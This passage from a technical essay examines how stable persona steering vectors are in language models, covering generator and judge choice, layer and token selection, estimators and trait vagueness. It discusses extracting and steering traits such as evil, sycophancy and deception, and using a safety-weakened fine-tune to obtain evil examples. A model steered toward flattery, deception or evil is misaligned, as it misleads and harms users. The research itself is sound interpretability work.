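| Below 30 or above 70 (main rule) | 1.000 | 0.864 |
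| Below 20 or above 80 | 0.998 | 0.865 |
| Below 10 or above 90 | 0.978 | 0.850 |
| The 30 most extreme | 0.980 | 0.854 |
| The 20 most extreme | 0.972 | 0.845 |
| The 10 most extreme | 0.958 | 0.832 |

The 1.000 is the main matrix compared with itself, which leaves five comparisons. All five are 0.958 or above, even though the last rule could take its ten responses from a single scenario or character. Once the judge has removed the unclear responses, it hardly matters which of the remaining ones the researcher uses.

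All six rules only narrow a pool that had already passed the 30/70 filter, so the test doesn't cover a looser filter or another judge. This matters because the 30/70 filter isn't very accurate. It kept 82% of the responses in which human annotators saw the intended end of the trait, but also 37% of those in which they didn't. A stricter cut-off won't remove these mistaken responses if the judge gave them extreme scores.

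The 112 traits with enough responses under every rule are also easier than average. Their correlation with human ratings under the main rule is 0.864, compared with 0.765 for all 385 traits. The test leaves out traits for which the model rarely gives a clear response, and the cut-off probably matters most for those. Like any comparison of similarity matrices, the test would also miss a change that rotated all the directions together.

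Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced the judge with another. The directions obtained with the two judges agreed closely for evil and also for the other three traits (sycophantic, impolite and humorous), where the cosines were at least 0.93. Unlike Geng and colleagues' rules, the second judge could accept responses that the first had rejected.

For evil, the cosine was lowest with dialogue (0.928), where the fewest pairs passed the filter. When few pairs pass, each pair the judges disagree on has more influence. Suppose both judges filtered the same 100 dialogue pairs and each kept 14. With the noise ratio of 25 assumed earlier, a cosine of 0.928 would mean that about 89% of the pairs they kept were the same. So the result may mainly show that two judges with the same scoring prompt choose nearly the same examples. If the generator had written a different scoring prompt, both judges could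 have chosen different examples.

### The missing test

To measure the effect of the generator, a researcher could:

1. Give the same template and trait description to at least three generator models from different developers.
2. Run each model at least three times at its normal sampling temperature, with new prompts and questions every time.
3. Keep the target model, judge model and layer the same, and use one common scoring prompt.
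4. Compute the cosines between runs of the same generator and between runs of different generators.
5. Repeat this for several dozen traits.

The sampling temperature matters because a model gives nearly the same output each time at temperature 0, the setting Geng and colleagues used for the first draft of their scenarios. Reruns at that setting would agree almost perfectly, and a researcher relying on them would take one arbitrary set of scenarios as typical of the model.

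Suppose directions from repeated runs have a cosine of 0.90 with each other for generator A and 0.80 for generator B, and the cosine between an A direction and a B direction is 0.60. The noise-corrected cosine is 0.60/√(0.90 × 0.80) = 0.71, so the two generators would give different directions even if each were averaged over unlimited runs. To find the cause, the researcher could combine A's system prompts with B's questions, and B's system prompts with A's questions. If directions are more similar when they share a source of system prompts than when they share a source of questions, the difference more likely comes from how the generators interpret the trait than from the range of questions they write.

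A classifier can help test whether a generator's style survives the subtraction. With 50 traits and three generators, each writing five pairs of system prompts per trait, one run of each generator gives 1,500 prompts in total. The researcher trains the classifier to identify the generator from the prompts for 40 traits, then tests it on the other ten so that it can't rely on the vocabulary of particular traits. Given the results in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, the classifier will probably succeed, but that wouldn't show that the style affects the directions.

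A second classifier should therefore take as input only the difference between the two prompts in each pair, which the researcher can compute by converting both to vectors with a text-embedding model and subtracting one from the other. If the first classifier does well and the second is no better than chance (one in three), each generator's style is probably the same in both prompts and mostly cancels. If the second also does well, the generators differ in how they contrast a trait with its opposite, and this difference could well carry over into the directions.

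In the meantime, averaging the directions from several generators should reduce the influence of any one of them. This is better than pooling the responses, which gives larger datasets more weight. Moskvoretskii and colleagues pooled the responses from their three kinds of prompt, which different models helped write. If each kind started with the same number of pairs, the pass rates given earlier imply that 63% of the pooled data came from descriptions and only 12% from dialogue. Scaling the three directions to equal length before averaging would give each the same weight, although the smallest dataset would then contribute more noise.

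## Choosing the layer and the token position

After collecting the responses, researchers choose which layer and token position to read activations from. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers, so one set of responses gives 28 candidate directions for each trait. At each layer, researchers can also read the last token of the prompt, or average over the prompt or the response. The options are easy to test, but trying them all and keeping whichever looks best makes the result look better than it is.

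### Why neighbouring layers are comparable

Comparing vectors from different layers would be meaningless if each layer used its own coordinates, but all layers add to the same running total. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, write a layer's update in two steps (leaving out normalisation):

h′ = h + A(h)

h_next = h′ + M(h′)

Here h is the residual stream at the layer's input, A is the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and M is the output of a small network that processes each token separately. So entry 500 of the activation after layer 12 is entry 500 after layer 11 plus whatever layer 12 added.

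Trait directions also add up across layers, because averaging and subtracting preserve sums. If v is the direction at one layer and w is the difference of means of the next layer's updates, the next layer's direction is v + w. Suppose each w is half as long as the current direction and perpendicular to the original direction and to every earlier w. Neighbouring layers then have a cosine of 1/√1.25, or 0.89. But the squared length grows by a factor of 1.25 per layer, reaching 9.3 times the original after ten layers, so the first and last directions have a cosine of only 1/√9.3, or 0.33.

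In this example, the original direction is fully intact, and the cosine is low only because later layers added so much to it. The cosine would also be low if a layer had subtracted v and added something else. We can distinguish the two cases by dividing the dot product of the earlier and later directions by the squared length of the earlier one. The result is 1 if the earlier direction is intact and 0 if later layers removed it.

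Even a result of 0 wouldn't mean that the model had lost the trait, because later layers may represent it with a different direction. Testing whether the later layer's direction still separates new trait responses from their opposites would check for a loss. Directions from different layers can also represent different things. Vennemeyer and colleagues' directions for agreeing with true and with false claims separated only in later layers, so an early direction may represent a broader trait than a later one.

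### Three tests across layers

A cosine heatmap shows the cosine between the directions from every pair of layers. If both directions come from the same responses, their noise is correlated, because the residual stream carries noise forward along with the trait. Neighbouring layers would therefore have high cosines even if the data contained no trait.

To avoid this, the researcher can compute the rows of the grid from one half of the data and the columns from the other half. The diagonal then holds the split-half cosine at each layer, which is the second test. The researcher can use these split-half cosines to correct the off-diagonal cosines for attenuation, as with reruns. If layers 10 and 20 have split-half cosines of 0.50 and 0.90 and a cosine of 0.30 with each other, the corrected value is 0.30/√(0.50 × 0.90) = 0.45, so part of the apparent change between these layers was noise at layer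 10.

The split-half cosine shows which layers give noisy directions, but it is a poor criterion for choosing a layer. An early layer could score very well because its direction tracks words that are common in trait responses.

The third test tabulates the cosines between traits at each of two layers, then computes the Mantel correlation between the two tables. As with prompt framings, the result doesn't change if all of a layer's directions rotate together. If a trait's directions at the two layers had a cosine of 0.1 but the Mantel correlation was 0.95, that would mean the model represents the traits by new directions but keeps the relations between them.

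The usual significance test for a correlation doesn't work here because each trait affects a whole row of the table. Geng and colleagues instead shuffle the order of the traits in one table 10,000 times, moving rows and columns together, and recompute the correlation each time. The test needs many traits. Their 385 traits give 73,920 pairs, whereas six would give only 15. As with the heatmap, the two layers' tables should come from separate halves of the data.

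### What the layer sweeps found

Izawa and colleagues drew cosine heatmaps for six traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and a defeatist trait they call "loser". In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the directions change gradually in the early layers, shift sharply when attention at layer 20 adds its output, and then stay nearly constant up to the final layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has a similar shift at layer 14.

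If this is right, extracting a direction from layer 21 or from layer 26 of the Qwen model should make little difference, but layers 18 and 21 should give quite different directions. Layer numbering would also matter, because "layer 20" can mean the residual stream before or after the layer's update, and some software counts layers from 0 and some from 1. A mismatch of one layer is harmless in most of the model, but here it could lead one researcher to extract the direction from before the shift and another from after it.

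To check whether the shift has to do with traits, Izawa and colleagues averaged the activations on responses to 1,000 ordinary questions and compared those averages across layers. Llama had no sharp shift at layer 14, while Qwen had a weaker pattern somewhat like the one for traits. However, these averages include everything the responses have in common, which a difference of means would subtract. A closer control would be the difference in mean activations between two unrelated groups of responses, such as answers about cooking and answers about travel. The heatmaps also use activations after normalisation, which multiplies each entry by a learned factor. These factors vary between layers, so they may account for some of the change.

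An experiment on the Qwen model gives better evidence. Izawa and colleagues set the outputs of the attention heads that contributed most to the trait directions in layers 20, 15 and 19 to zero, and trait scores fell sharply. Disabling random heads had no such effect. So the attention heads at layer 20 seem to help produce the traits, although they aren't the only ones that do.

*PERSONA* compares five layers of the same Qwen model by steering. At each layer, it extracts one vector for each end of each Big Five trait, adds the vector at that layer with a coefficient of 1, and has a judge score the responses. The table gives the average score over all ten traits and the individual scores for four of them. The unsteered scores come from a separate experiment in the same paper.

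| Layer | Average of ten traits | Careless | Nervous | Outgoing | Self-interested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.4 | 2.8 | 13.0 | 45.4 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 50.5 | 3.6 | 14.1 | 48.3 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 9.0 | 17.2 | 56.5 | 8.0 |
| 15 | 56.9 | 15.6 | 19.5 | 65.6 | 8.7 |
| 20 | 71.4 | 84.4 | 45.5 | 84.4 | 10.7 |
| 25 | 56.7 | 17.5 | 21.2 | 63.9 | 8.2 |

Layer 20 has the highest average and the highest score for eight of the ten traits. The other two, dependable and calm, score above 93 at every layer, so steering can raise them very little. Carelessness accounts for nearly half of layer 20's lead over layer 15.

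This sweep measures how useful the direction is at each layer, but provides little information about how the direction changes between layers. The heatmaps suggest that directions in this model hardly change between layers 20 and 25, yet steering is much less effective at layer 25. This may be because only a few layers remain after layer 25 to act on the added vector. The two papers use different traits, so this comparison isn't conclusive. The vectors also differ in length from layer to layer, so a coefficient of 1 doesn't steer equally strongly at every layer. A fairer sweep would try several coefficients at each layer and compare the best trait scores among those that keep the text coherent.

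Geng and colleagues computed the Mantel correlation with human ratings at each layer they tested. The correlation was highest at layer 20 whether the prompts named the trait, a character or both, and reached 0.765 for the combined prompts. It was significant at every layer, so the other layers also contain some of the structure. However, they did not compare the layers with each other, and two layers could match the human ratings equally well and still differ considerably.

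Three different measures therefore favor layer 20. Chen and colleagues also chose it when they introduced persona vectors, for every trait except hallucination, where they preferred layer 16. But all of this evidence comes from one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The steering results are also imprecise, because Chen and colleagues tested only every fourth layer and *PERSONA* only every fifth. Both tested layer 20, so they would probably have chosen it even if the best layer were 19 or 21.

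The results for other models are less tidy.

| Model | Layers where Izawa and colleagues found a sharp shift | Layers where adding the attention output's own trait vector worked well |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20 | 20 (19 for hallucination) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14 | 14 |
| Gemma-3-12B-it | several | 18, 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | no clear shift | 27, 32 and 39, depending on the trait |

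Layer 20 is about 70% of the way through the small Qwen model, and layer 14 is 44% of the way through Llama's 32 layers, so even a rule based on relative depth doesn't carry over between them. The two larger models may have no single best layer.

### Choosing a layer for each trait and prompt

In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) try to avoid depending on a fixed layer. For each Big Five trait, they add a very small multiple of the trait vector at each layer while the model reads neutral prompts. They then choose the layer where this most changes the model's next-token prediction. During use, they also find the layer where steering most changes the output for the current prompt, and steer at both layers, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

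They measured the effect as the gap between trait scores when steering up and when steering down, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Layers steered | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gemma-3-4B-it |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.64 | 2.8 |
| The trait's fixed layer | 1.47 | 2.06 |
| The prompt's layer | 0.98 | 1.8 |

Steering at both layers clearly works best, but the reason is uncertain because the combined method, unlike the others, both uses two layers and adapts to the prompt. Steering at two fixed layers with the same weights would show whether the adaptation helps. The selection rule also picks the layer where the vector changes the output most, whether or not the change is related to the trait.

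Bhandari and colleagues average each trait's directions over layers and use the result wherever they steer. This partly assumes that a trait has the same direction at different layers, and their method provides no evidence that it does. If the directions at four layers were perpendicular, their equally weighted average would have a cosine of only 0.5 with each of them. A heatmap of the cosines between layers' directions would show whether averaging makes sense and which layers to include.

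### How picking the best layer distorts the result

Every measured score contains some error, and the highest of many scores is likely to be an overestimate. If steering raises a trait score by exactly 10 points at every layer of a 28-layer model, and the measurement errors are independent with a standard deviation of 3, the best layer will appear to give a gain of about 16 points. With only five layers, the apparent gain would be about 13.5. In practice, neighbouring layers have similar errors, so the exaggeration is smaller.

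*PERSONA* appears to choose its layer using the same held-out questions on which it reports the effects of steering. This probably biases the average only slightly, because layer 20 leads layer 15 by 14.5 points. A second set of scores in the paper, apparently for the same layer and coefficient, averages 71.7, compared with 71.4 for the first. But both sets use the same questions, so their agreement doesn't show how much the result would change with different ones.

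The best layer can be much less certain for a single trait. The self-interested vector scores 10.7 at layer 20 and 8.7 at layer 15, but in the second set of scores, layer 20 gets 12.6. Two measurements of the same setting therefore differ by 1.9 points, about as much as the 2.0 points between the layers, so we can't be sure that layer 20 is better for this trait.

Geng and colleagues' correlation of 0.765 at layer 20 is unbiased if they adopted that layer from Chen and colleagues before running their sweep, but biased slightly upward if they chose it because the correlation was highest there.

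The remedy is to choose the layer on one part of the data and report results on another. For a steering effect, this takes one set of questions to extract the directions, a second to choose the layer and a third to measure the effect. With the usual 40 questions, the sets could have 20, 10 and 10. The researcher can then swap the two sets of ten, repeat the procedure and average the results. A split-half cosine needs only two sets, one to choose the layer and one to compute the cosine at that layer. For a Mantel correlation with human ratings, the researcher can choose the layer on half of the traits and report the correlation among the other half.

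Bhandari and colleagues largely avoid the problem when choosing the layer, because they use neutral prompts and no trait scores. But they use trait and fluency scores to set the steering strength, so that choice could be biased if the scores came from the same questions they report results on.

If a researcher used the data to choose layer 20, a bootstrap that keeps the layer fixed makes the direction look more stable than it is, because a different sample might have led to another layer. To account for this, the researcher has to choose the layer again in every bootstrap sample, extract the direction from that layer, and compare it with the original direction.

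Suppose the selection procedure picks layer 20 again in 70% of the bootstrap samples, giving directions with a cosine of 0.95 with the original. In the other 30% it picks layer 14, where the cosine is 0.40. The average is 0.79, compared with 0.95 if the layer had stayed fixed. Reporting how often the procedure picked each layer would explain the drop. The researcher should also check how well each chosen direction separates trait responses from their opposites in data not used to choose the layer.

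Before resampling, the questions should be split into one set for extraction and one for choosing the layer, so that copies of the same question can't end up in both. The criterion for choosing the layer should also take little compute. Testing how well each direction separates saved responses requires no new responses, while steering on 20 questions at 28 layers for each of 100 bootstrap samples would require 56,000.

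### Token position

Braun's lowest cosine between prompt types, 0.07, was between directions read at different tokens, but the prompts differed as well.

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, compared positions more directly in Llama 3.3 70B. The model answered a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, rating its agreement with each item and explaining the rating. The ratings gave each character a score for each trait, and the explanations served as the character's description. Frising and Balcells then put each description in a system prompt, asked the model ten general questions, and used linear regression to find a direction that predicted the trait scores.

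In the test of the extraversion directions, the model chose five statements about itself from a set of five extraverted and five introverted ones.

| Activations used for the direction | Effect of steering on the choice |
|---|---|
| Average over the prompt | most reliable, with a steady shift from introverted to extraverted statements |
| Average over the response | more gradual, but less reliable |
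| Last token of the prompt | no reliable effect |

The last-token direction failed to steer the model, even though the researchers added the vectors at the last token of the prompt. Last-token directions were still very good at detection, clearly separating adjectives associated with the two ends of each of the five traits, best in the middle and late layers. Directions for the same trait from different token positions were also reasonably similar at layer 18, the layer the paper shows in detail, so moderate similarity between two directions evidently doesn't guarantee that both will steer.

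The prompt average may have succeeded partly because the test resembled the prompts. The prompts contained explanations of answers to a personality questionnaire, so their average could easily represent the vocabulary of such questionnaires. The ten test statements also came from personality questionnaires, five of them from the same one used in the prompts. A test with everyday situations would be more convincing, but Frising and Balcells saw little effect of steering when they inspected the model's answers to open-ended questions.

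The last token can also work for steering. Bhandari and colleagues took activations at the last token of complete example texts, and their vectors steered several models. At that point the model has processed the whole example, whereas at the end of a prompt it hasn't generated anything yet. A paper that reports using "the last token" therefore needs to specify whether that token ends a prompt or a complete example.

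The researcher can measure how much the position matters with the same split used for layers. They compute the prompt-average direction from half of the characters and the response-average direction from the other half, then correct the cosine between the two directions using the split-half cosine at each position.

### The estimator

Different formulas can also give different directions from the same activations. A difference of means measures how much each entry changes with the trait. Regression gives less weight to entries that also vary a lot for other reasons. Some researchers, including Bhandari and colleagues, first standardise the activations by dividing each entry by its standard deviation.

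In an invented example with two entries, the trait shifts both by 0.1. Unrelated variation is independent between the entries, with a standard deviation of 1 in one and 3 in the other.

| Estimator | Direction, ignoring length | Cosine with the difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 1) | 1.00 |
| Difference of means after standardising | (1, 1/3) | 0.89 |
| Regression | (1, 1/9) | 0.78 |

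More data won't make the regression and difference-of-means directions converge, because the two methods estimate different quantities. Regression finds the combination of activation entries that best predicts the trait, which makes it suitable for detection. The difference of means is the average change in activations that accompanies the trait, so it may be a better vector to add when steering. Researchers should therefore use one estimator throughout a stability test, or treat the estimator as another choice to vary.

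Regression can also leave the direction partly undetermined. Frising and Balcells averaged the activations of all characters with the same trait score before fitting. Ten items rated from 1 to 5 allow at most 41 different scores, or 410 data points if they kept the ten questions separate. An activation in Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 entries, so infinitely many directions can fit those points perfectly, and standard software returns the shortest one. They say the averaging made the directions consistent across prompts. Computing the directions from two separate halves of the characters would still be a useful check, because a perfect fit is possible even if the scores are random.

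They also tried singular value decomposition, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most and ignores the trait scores. At the last token, its directions were almost perpendicular to those from regression, and steering with them had no reliable effect. The activations may vary most for reasons unrelated to the trait, such as the topic of the question, so the low cosine isn't evidence that the trait direction is unstable.

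## Why vague traits may be less stable than concrete ones

The choice of trait may affect a direction's stability as much as the choice of layer or prompt. The direction for "sycophantic" plausibly varies more from one extraction to the next than the direction for "uses bullet points", because "sycophantic" is vaguer. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of this. It might be true for at least five reasons, several of which have little to do with vagueness.

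A vague description leaves open which behaviours count, but a description can be abstract without being vague. "Tries to make the user believe something false" is abstract, because a model could do it in many ways, but most people would agree on which responses qualify. They would probably agree much less about which responses are "deep".

### One word for several behaviours

Suppose that "sycophantic" covers flattery, agreement with false claims and yielding under pressure, and that the three behaviours have perpendicular directions of equal length. One generator model's prompts elicit them in the proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another's in the proportions 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. (All these numbers are invented.) A difference of means averages over the responses, so the two trait directions are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and their cosine similarity is

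(0.12 + 0.09 + 0.05) / (√0.46 × √0.38) = 0.62

The two directions are 52 degrees apart, yet both would pass a split-half test. If every pair of responses shows exactly one of the behaviours and there is no other noise, the noise ratio k is 0.54/0.46 = 1.2 for the first set and 0.62/0.38 = 1.6 for the second. With 100 pairs per half, both split-half cosines are above 0.98. More data would only bring each direction closer to the mix of behaviours in its own set.

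A description that covers a single behaviour avoids the problem because there is nothing to reweight. But vagueness makes a direction less stable only if the behaviours have different directions. If every pair of the three behaviours' directions had a cosine of 0.5, the cosine between the two mixes would rise from 0.62 to 0.89. A word that people find vague could therefore still have quite a stable direction.

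The behaviours grouped under sycophancy seem to be different inside the model. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that praise and agreement with false claims have nearly perpendicular directions, and they also steered with each one. In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, adding the agreement direction made the model accept more false claims but barely changed how often it praised the user, and adding the praise direction did the reverse. The pattern was similar in two smaller models.

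The word "sycophancy" doesn't specify which behaviour a generator model should write. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire study, quotes five online dictionaries, which all define sycophancy in terms of flattery or praise and don't mention agreeing with false claims. The study's starting list has nine facets, including uncritical evaluation, deference to authority, hedging, inauthenticity and excitement. If two prompt sets each stressed three of the nine at random, and the facets were perpendicular and equally strong, the expected cosine between the two directions would be 0.33. The real facets surely overlap, so the expected cosine would be higher in practice.

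Researchers can test whether the mix of behaviours explains a low cosine by labelling the behaviours in every response, resampling until both prompt sets have the same proportions of each, and recomputing the directions. In the example above, the cosine would rise from 0.62 to nearly 1.

Robertson and colleagues describe a check that takes less work and needs no labels. They compute a separate direction for each of a trait's five prompt pairs and tabulate the cosines between them. If the table splits into blocks, the prompts are eliciting different things. For "hallucinating" in Gemma 2 2B, two of the five pairs gave directions that were misaligned with the other three at most layers. In Gemma 3 27B, the outliers were a different two pairs, so the target model's interpretation of a prompt seems to matter as well as the wording of the description.

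### A weak contrast

If a model behaves dependably even when told not to, its "dependable" and "undependable" responses will be similar. The true mean difference is then small relative to the noise, which lowers the split-half cosine. The same thing happens when a cautious generator model writes mild prompts.

A weak contrast makes the estimate noisier but, unlike a change in the mix of behaviours, doesn't rotate the true direction. The directions from two prompt sets would have a low raw cosine but a noise-corrected cosine near 1, and collecting more pairs would solve the problem. Before doing so, a researcher can check for a weak contrast by measuring the gap between the judge's average scores for the two ends of the trait across all responses, including those the filter removed.

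The contrast can be strong even when the unsteered model already scores high on a trait. In *PERSONA*, the unsteered model is near the ceiling for "dependable", but if it readily acts undependable on request, the two sets of responses will differ a great deal and the direction may be very stable.

### When the model won't show one end

Safety training can remove one end of a trait almost entirely. For example, Geng and colleagues got too few harmful responses from a bare trait instruction on 18 of 54 morally loaded scales. Researchers usually drop such traits, which makes the remaining ones look more stable as a group than the full list would.

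If a model refuses only some harmful requests, the harmful responses it does give may be unusually mild. Suppose a prompt set for "evil" asks equally often for cruelty and rudeness, which have perpendicular directions, and the model refuses 90% of the requests for cruelty. Rude responses then make up 91% of the usable ones. The resulting direction has a cosine of 0.77 with the direction from an equal mix, even though the description and prompts are the same.

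In an extreme case from *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, gpt-oss-20b refused to produce any positive examples when the system prompt contained the word "evil", so the researchers took the direction from a fine-tuned variant with much weaker safety behaviour. Even this variant's responses that were meant to be evil averaged 56 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 41, which suggests that many were either thoroughly evil or hardly evil at all. Adding the direction to the original model raised its evil score to as much as 62. This is good evidence that the direction transfers, but it doesn't show that the original model would have given the same direction if it had produced positive examples.

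Whether a model suppresses a trait depends on how harmful the trait is rather than how vague it is. A model may refuse to recommend a specific way of hurting someone, which is a precise request, but will readily be "deep", which is a vague one. Because "evil" is both harmful and vague, a comparison of traits could easily attribute the effects of refusals to vagueness. Counting refusals at each end of the trait's scale helps to separate the two, as does adding a fictional character to the prompt, which gave Geng and colleagues enough harmful responses on every scale.

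### Judges who disagree

Random mistakes by the judge shorten the direction without changing where it points. Geng and colleagues' human annotators saw the intended end of the scale in 79% of the responses the judge kept, and the opposite end in 6%. If we treat the remaining, ambiguous responses as halfway between the ends, the mean difference has 0.79 − 0.06 = 0.73 of its full length. The noise ratio is then at least 1.9 times what it would be with a perfect judge.

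The annotators agreed with one another on 76% of the responses, and the judge agreed with them on 73%, so the judge was about as reliable as a person. The check covered 100 responses from ten scales, which is too few to show whether the vaguer scales caused more of the disagreement.

Disagreement about what the trait means is more serious. If one judge counts flattery as sycophancy and another counts only agreement, they will keep different responses, and the direction will change as it does when the prompts elicit a different mix of responses. Researchers can detect this by having several judges score the same saved responses, each with its own scoring prompt, and comparing the resulting directions. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced their judge, the directions barely changed, even for "sycophantic" and "evil". This is some evidence that judges are not a major cause of instability,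 at least when they work from similar instructions.

### Opposite acts in different contexts

A considerate person lowers her voice in a library and raises it to warn someone about a car. We can write the activation difference as t + u for the first situation and t − u for the second, where t is common to all considerate acts and u is the difference between being quiet and being loud. Averaging over equal numbers of both situations cancels u and leaves t, so the average is close to zero if t is short.

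Unequal numbers of each kind of question can change the direction a lot. Suppose t and u are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 2. A prompt set in which 80% of the questions call for quiet gives the direction (1, 1.2), and one in which 30% do gives (1, −0.8). The cosine between the two directions is 0.02, although every response in both sets is considerate.

Comparing activation differences by question can reveal such a reversal. Differences from the same question should have high cosines with each other, and differences from separate questions should fall into two groups that point in roughly opposite directions. Robertson and colleagues' "concept granularity" would detect this. It is the average cosine between differences from the same question but different prompt pairs, divided by the average cosine over all differences. In the example, with equal numbers of both situations, the granularity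 would be about 5.

The highest value Robertson and colleagues report for any of their 20 traits is 1.30, for including many numbers and dates, so none of the traits comes close to a complete reversal. However, several of these traits are defined as behaviours the model should show whatever the topic. For example, a model told to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer is never in a situation that calls for the opposite. Traits such as "considerate" or "fair" could give different results.

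A direction can also shift from one input to another without reversing. The steering method *IDEEA* (2026) clusters the activations at each end of a concept and chooses a direction for each input, on the grounds that a single direction averages over this variation.

### Telling the causes apart

The five causes leave different traces when a researcher extracts the direction from at least two independent prompt sets.

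| Cause | Split-half cosine within a prompt set | Noise-corrected cosine between prompt sets | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of behaviours | high | low | rises if both sets have the same mix |
| Weak contrast | low | near 1 | small gap between the judge's scores for the two ends |
| Suppressed end | low if few responses survive | low if refusals change the mix | many refusals at one end only |
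| Judge disagreement | slightly lower | near 1 for random mistakes, low for different readings of the trait | rescore the same responses |
| Context reversal | high with enough questions | low if the sets favour different situations | opposite directions for different questions |

The split-half test here divides the responses at random, so both halves contain the same prompts and questions. Only the mix of behaviours follows directly from a vague description. A vague description can make the other four more likely, but they can also occur with a precise one.

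### The nearest evidence on stability

Robertson and colleagues come closest to measuring stability trait by trait. For each trait, they used 500 activation differences, from five prompt pairs and 100 questions, to measure how much each source contributed to the variation in direction. On average, the question accounted for 42%, the prompt pair for 16%, and the particular combination of the two for another 42%. They conclude that the prompt pair matters little.

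I would expect the choice of prompt pairs to affect the stability of the final direction more than the choice of questions, because the average runs over 100 questions but only five prompt pairs. A rough calculation from the reported percentages supports this. After correcting for the number of prompt pairs and questions, prompt pairs account for about 0.19 of the total variance and questions for about 0.32. Dividing the first by 5 and the second by 100 gives 0.039 and 0.003. The choice of prompt pairs would therefore cause about 90% of the noise in the final direction.

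Traits differ in how much the question matters, and their ranking was fairly consistent across models, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.87 between pairs. "Humorous" and "sycophantic" depended heavily on the question, while "hallucinating" and "moralizing" did not. The ranking doesn't seem to reflect vagueness, since "moralizing" is hardly more precise than "humorous".

Robertson and colleagues also note that very specific traits tend to have high granularity and abstract ones low granularity. They interpret this to mean that the directions for specific traits change more from question to question, which would be evidence against the idea that concrete traits are more stable.

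But low granularity can also be a sign that different prompt pairs give different directions. The numerator of the ratio compares only differences from separate prompt pairs, while about a fifth of the comparisons in the denominator are between differences from the same pair. The ratio can therefore be well below 1 only if differences from the same prompt pair are much more alike than differences from separate ones. For example, "hallucinating" has a granularity of 0.73 in Gemma 3 27B. If sharing a question doesn't make two differences less alike, the average cosine between differences that share neither a prompt pair nor a question is at most about 35% of the average for differences from the same prompt pair.

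Some abstract traits may thus be stable across questions but unstable across prompts, and instability across prompts is the worse problem when there are only five prompt pairs. But the pattern doesn't follow vagueness closely. In the same model, "cryptographic", which mostly means mentioning encryption often, has a granularity of 0.74, while "sycophantic" has 0.97 and "evil" has 1.02.

### Agreement with human ratings

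Geng and colleagues ranked 385 traits by how well the model's version of each matched the human one. For each trait, they correlated the model's similarities between that trait and every other trait with the corresponding similarities in human ratings. The median correlation was 0.80.

| Trait scale | Rank of 385 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| empath / psychopath | 1 | 0.92 |
| mad / glad | 2 | 0.92 |
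| positive / negative | 5 | 0.92 |
| Greek / Roman | 374 | 0.23 |
| Coke / Pepsi | 379 | 0.10 |
| melee / ranged | 380 | 0.05 |
| activist / nonpartisan | 385 | −0.14 |

They attribute the high correlations to clear behavioural signatures, and the low ones to vague cultural stereotypes and traits that don't apply to many characters. This explanation fits "Greek / Roman", but "positive / negative" is very vague and ranks fifth. "Melee / ranged" is fairly concrete and ranks near the bottom, as does "chronically single / serial dater".

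These correlations measure agreement with people, not stability. A model's direction for "Coke / Pepsi" could be perfectly repeatable yet unrelated to the volunteers' ratings. The ratings themselves may also be partly responsible for the low correlations, since Geng and colleagues say that ratings on many of the worst scales cluster near the midpoint.

A trait that has little to do with other traits will also score badly under this measure. Suppose that both sets of similarities contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected correlation is 0.16/0.17 = 0.94 for a trait whose true similarities to other traits have a standard deviation of 0.4, but only 0.0025/0.0125 = 0.20 if that standard deviation is 0.05. The gap between these correlations is about as large as the gap between those of "empath / psychopath" and "Greek / Roman", even though the errors are the same size.

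Geng and colleagues found that traits matched human ratings better when the judge's scores for a trait's two ends were further apart. The correlation was 0.31 across the 385 traits, so the gap accounts for about 10% of the variation. This supports weak contrast or judge error as a cause of poor matches, but it doesn't show that vague traits have smaller gaps.

Their data could test this more directly. They report only the overall median similarity between directions from different character pairs, but it would take little work to average the similarities for each trait and compare those averages with ratings of vagueness. The comparison would need to account for the differing numbers of responses per trait.

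### Which traits researchers can steer

Three studies compare how strongly steering changes a model's behaviour across many traits. They don't measure stability, but they show that whether a trait is concrete or abstract is a poor predictor of how steering with its direction will affect the model.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* sorts 53 traits into three groups. A trait is natural if the unsteered model scores at least 70 out of 100 and steering adds no more than 10 points. It is steerable if the model starts below 70 and steering adds at least 10 points. It is intractable if the model starts below 70 and steering adds less than 10 points, or if the extraction yields no usable examples.

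| Kind of trait | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, with "evil" left out |
| Elementary teaching | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agentic (carrying out tasks) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

Among the general traits, 16 were steerable in one model but only 7 in the other. Both models were given equally vague descriptions, so vagueness can't explain the difference. Differences in training are a more likely reason. The groups are also rough, because moving the 10-point cut-off to 5 or 15 reclassifies up to ten traits per model.

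A natural trait may or may not have a stable direction. The study didn't systematically steer traits downwards, so it doesn't show whether the directions of natural traits work in reverse.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and compared the results with those from prompting the same model.

| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
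|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

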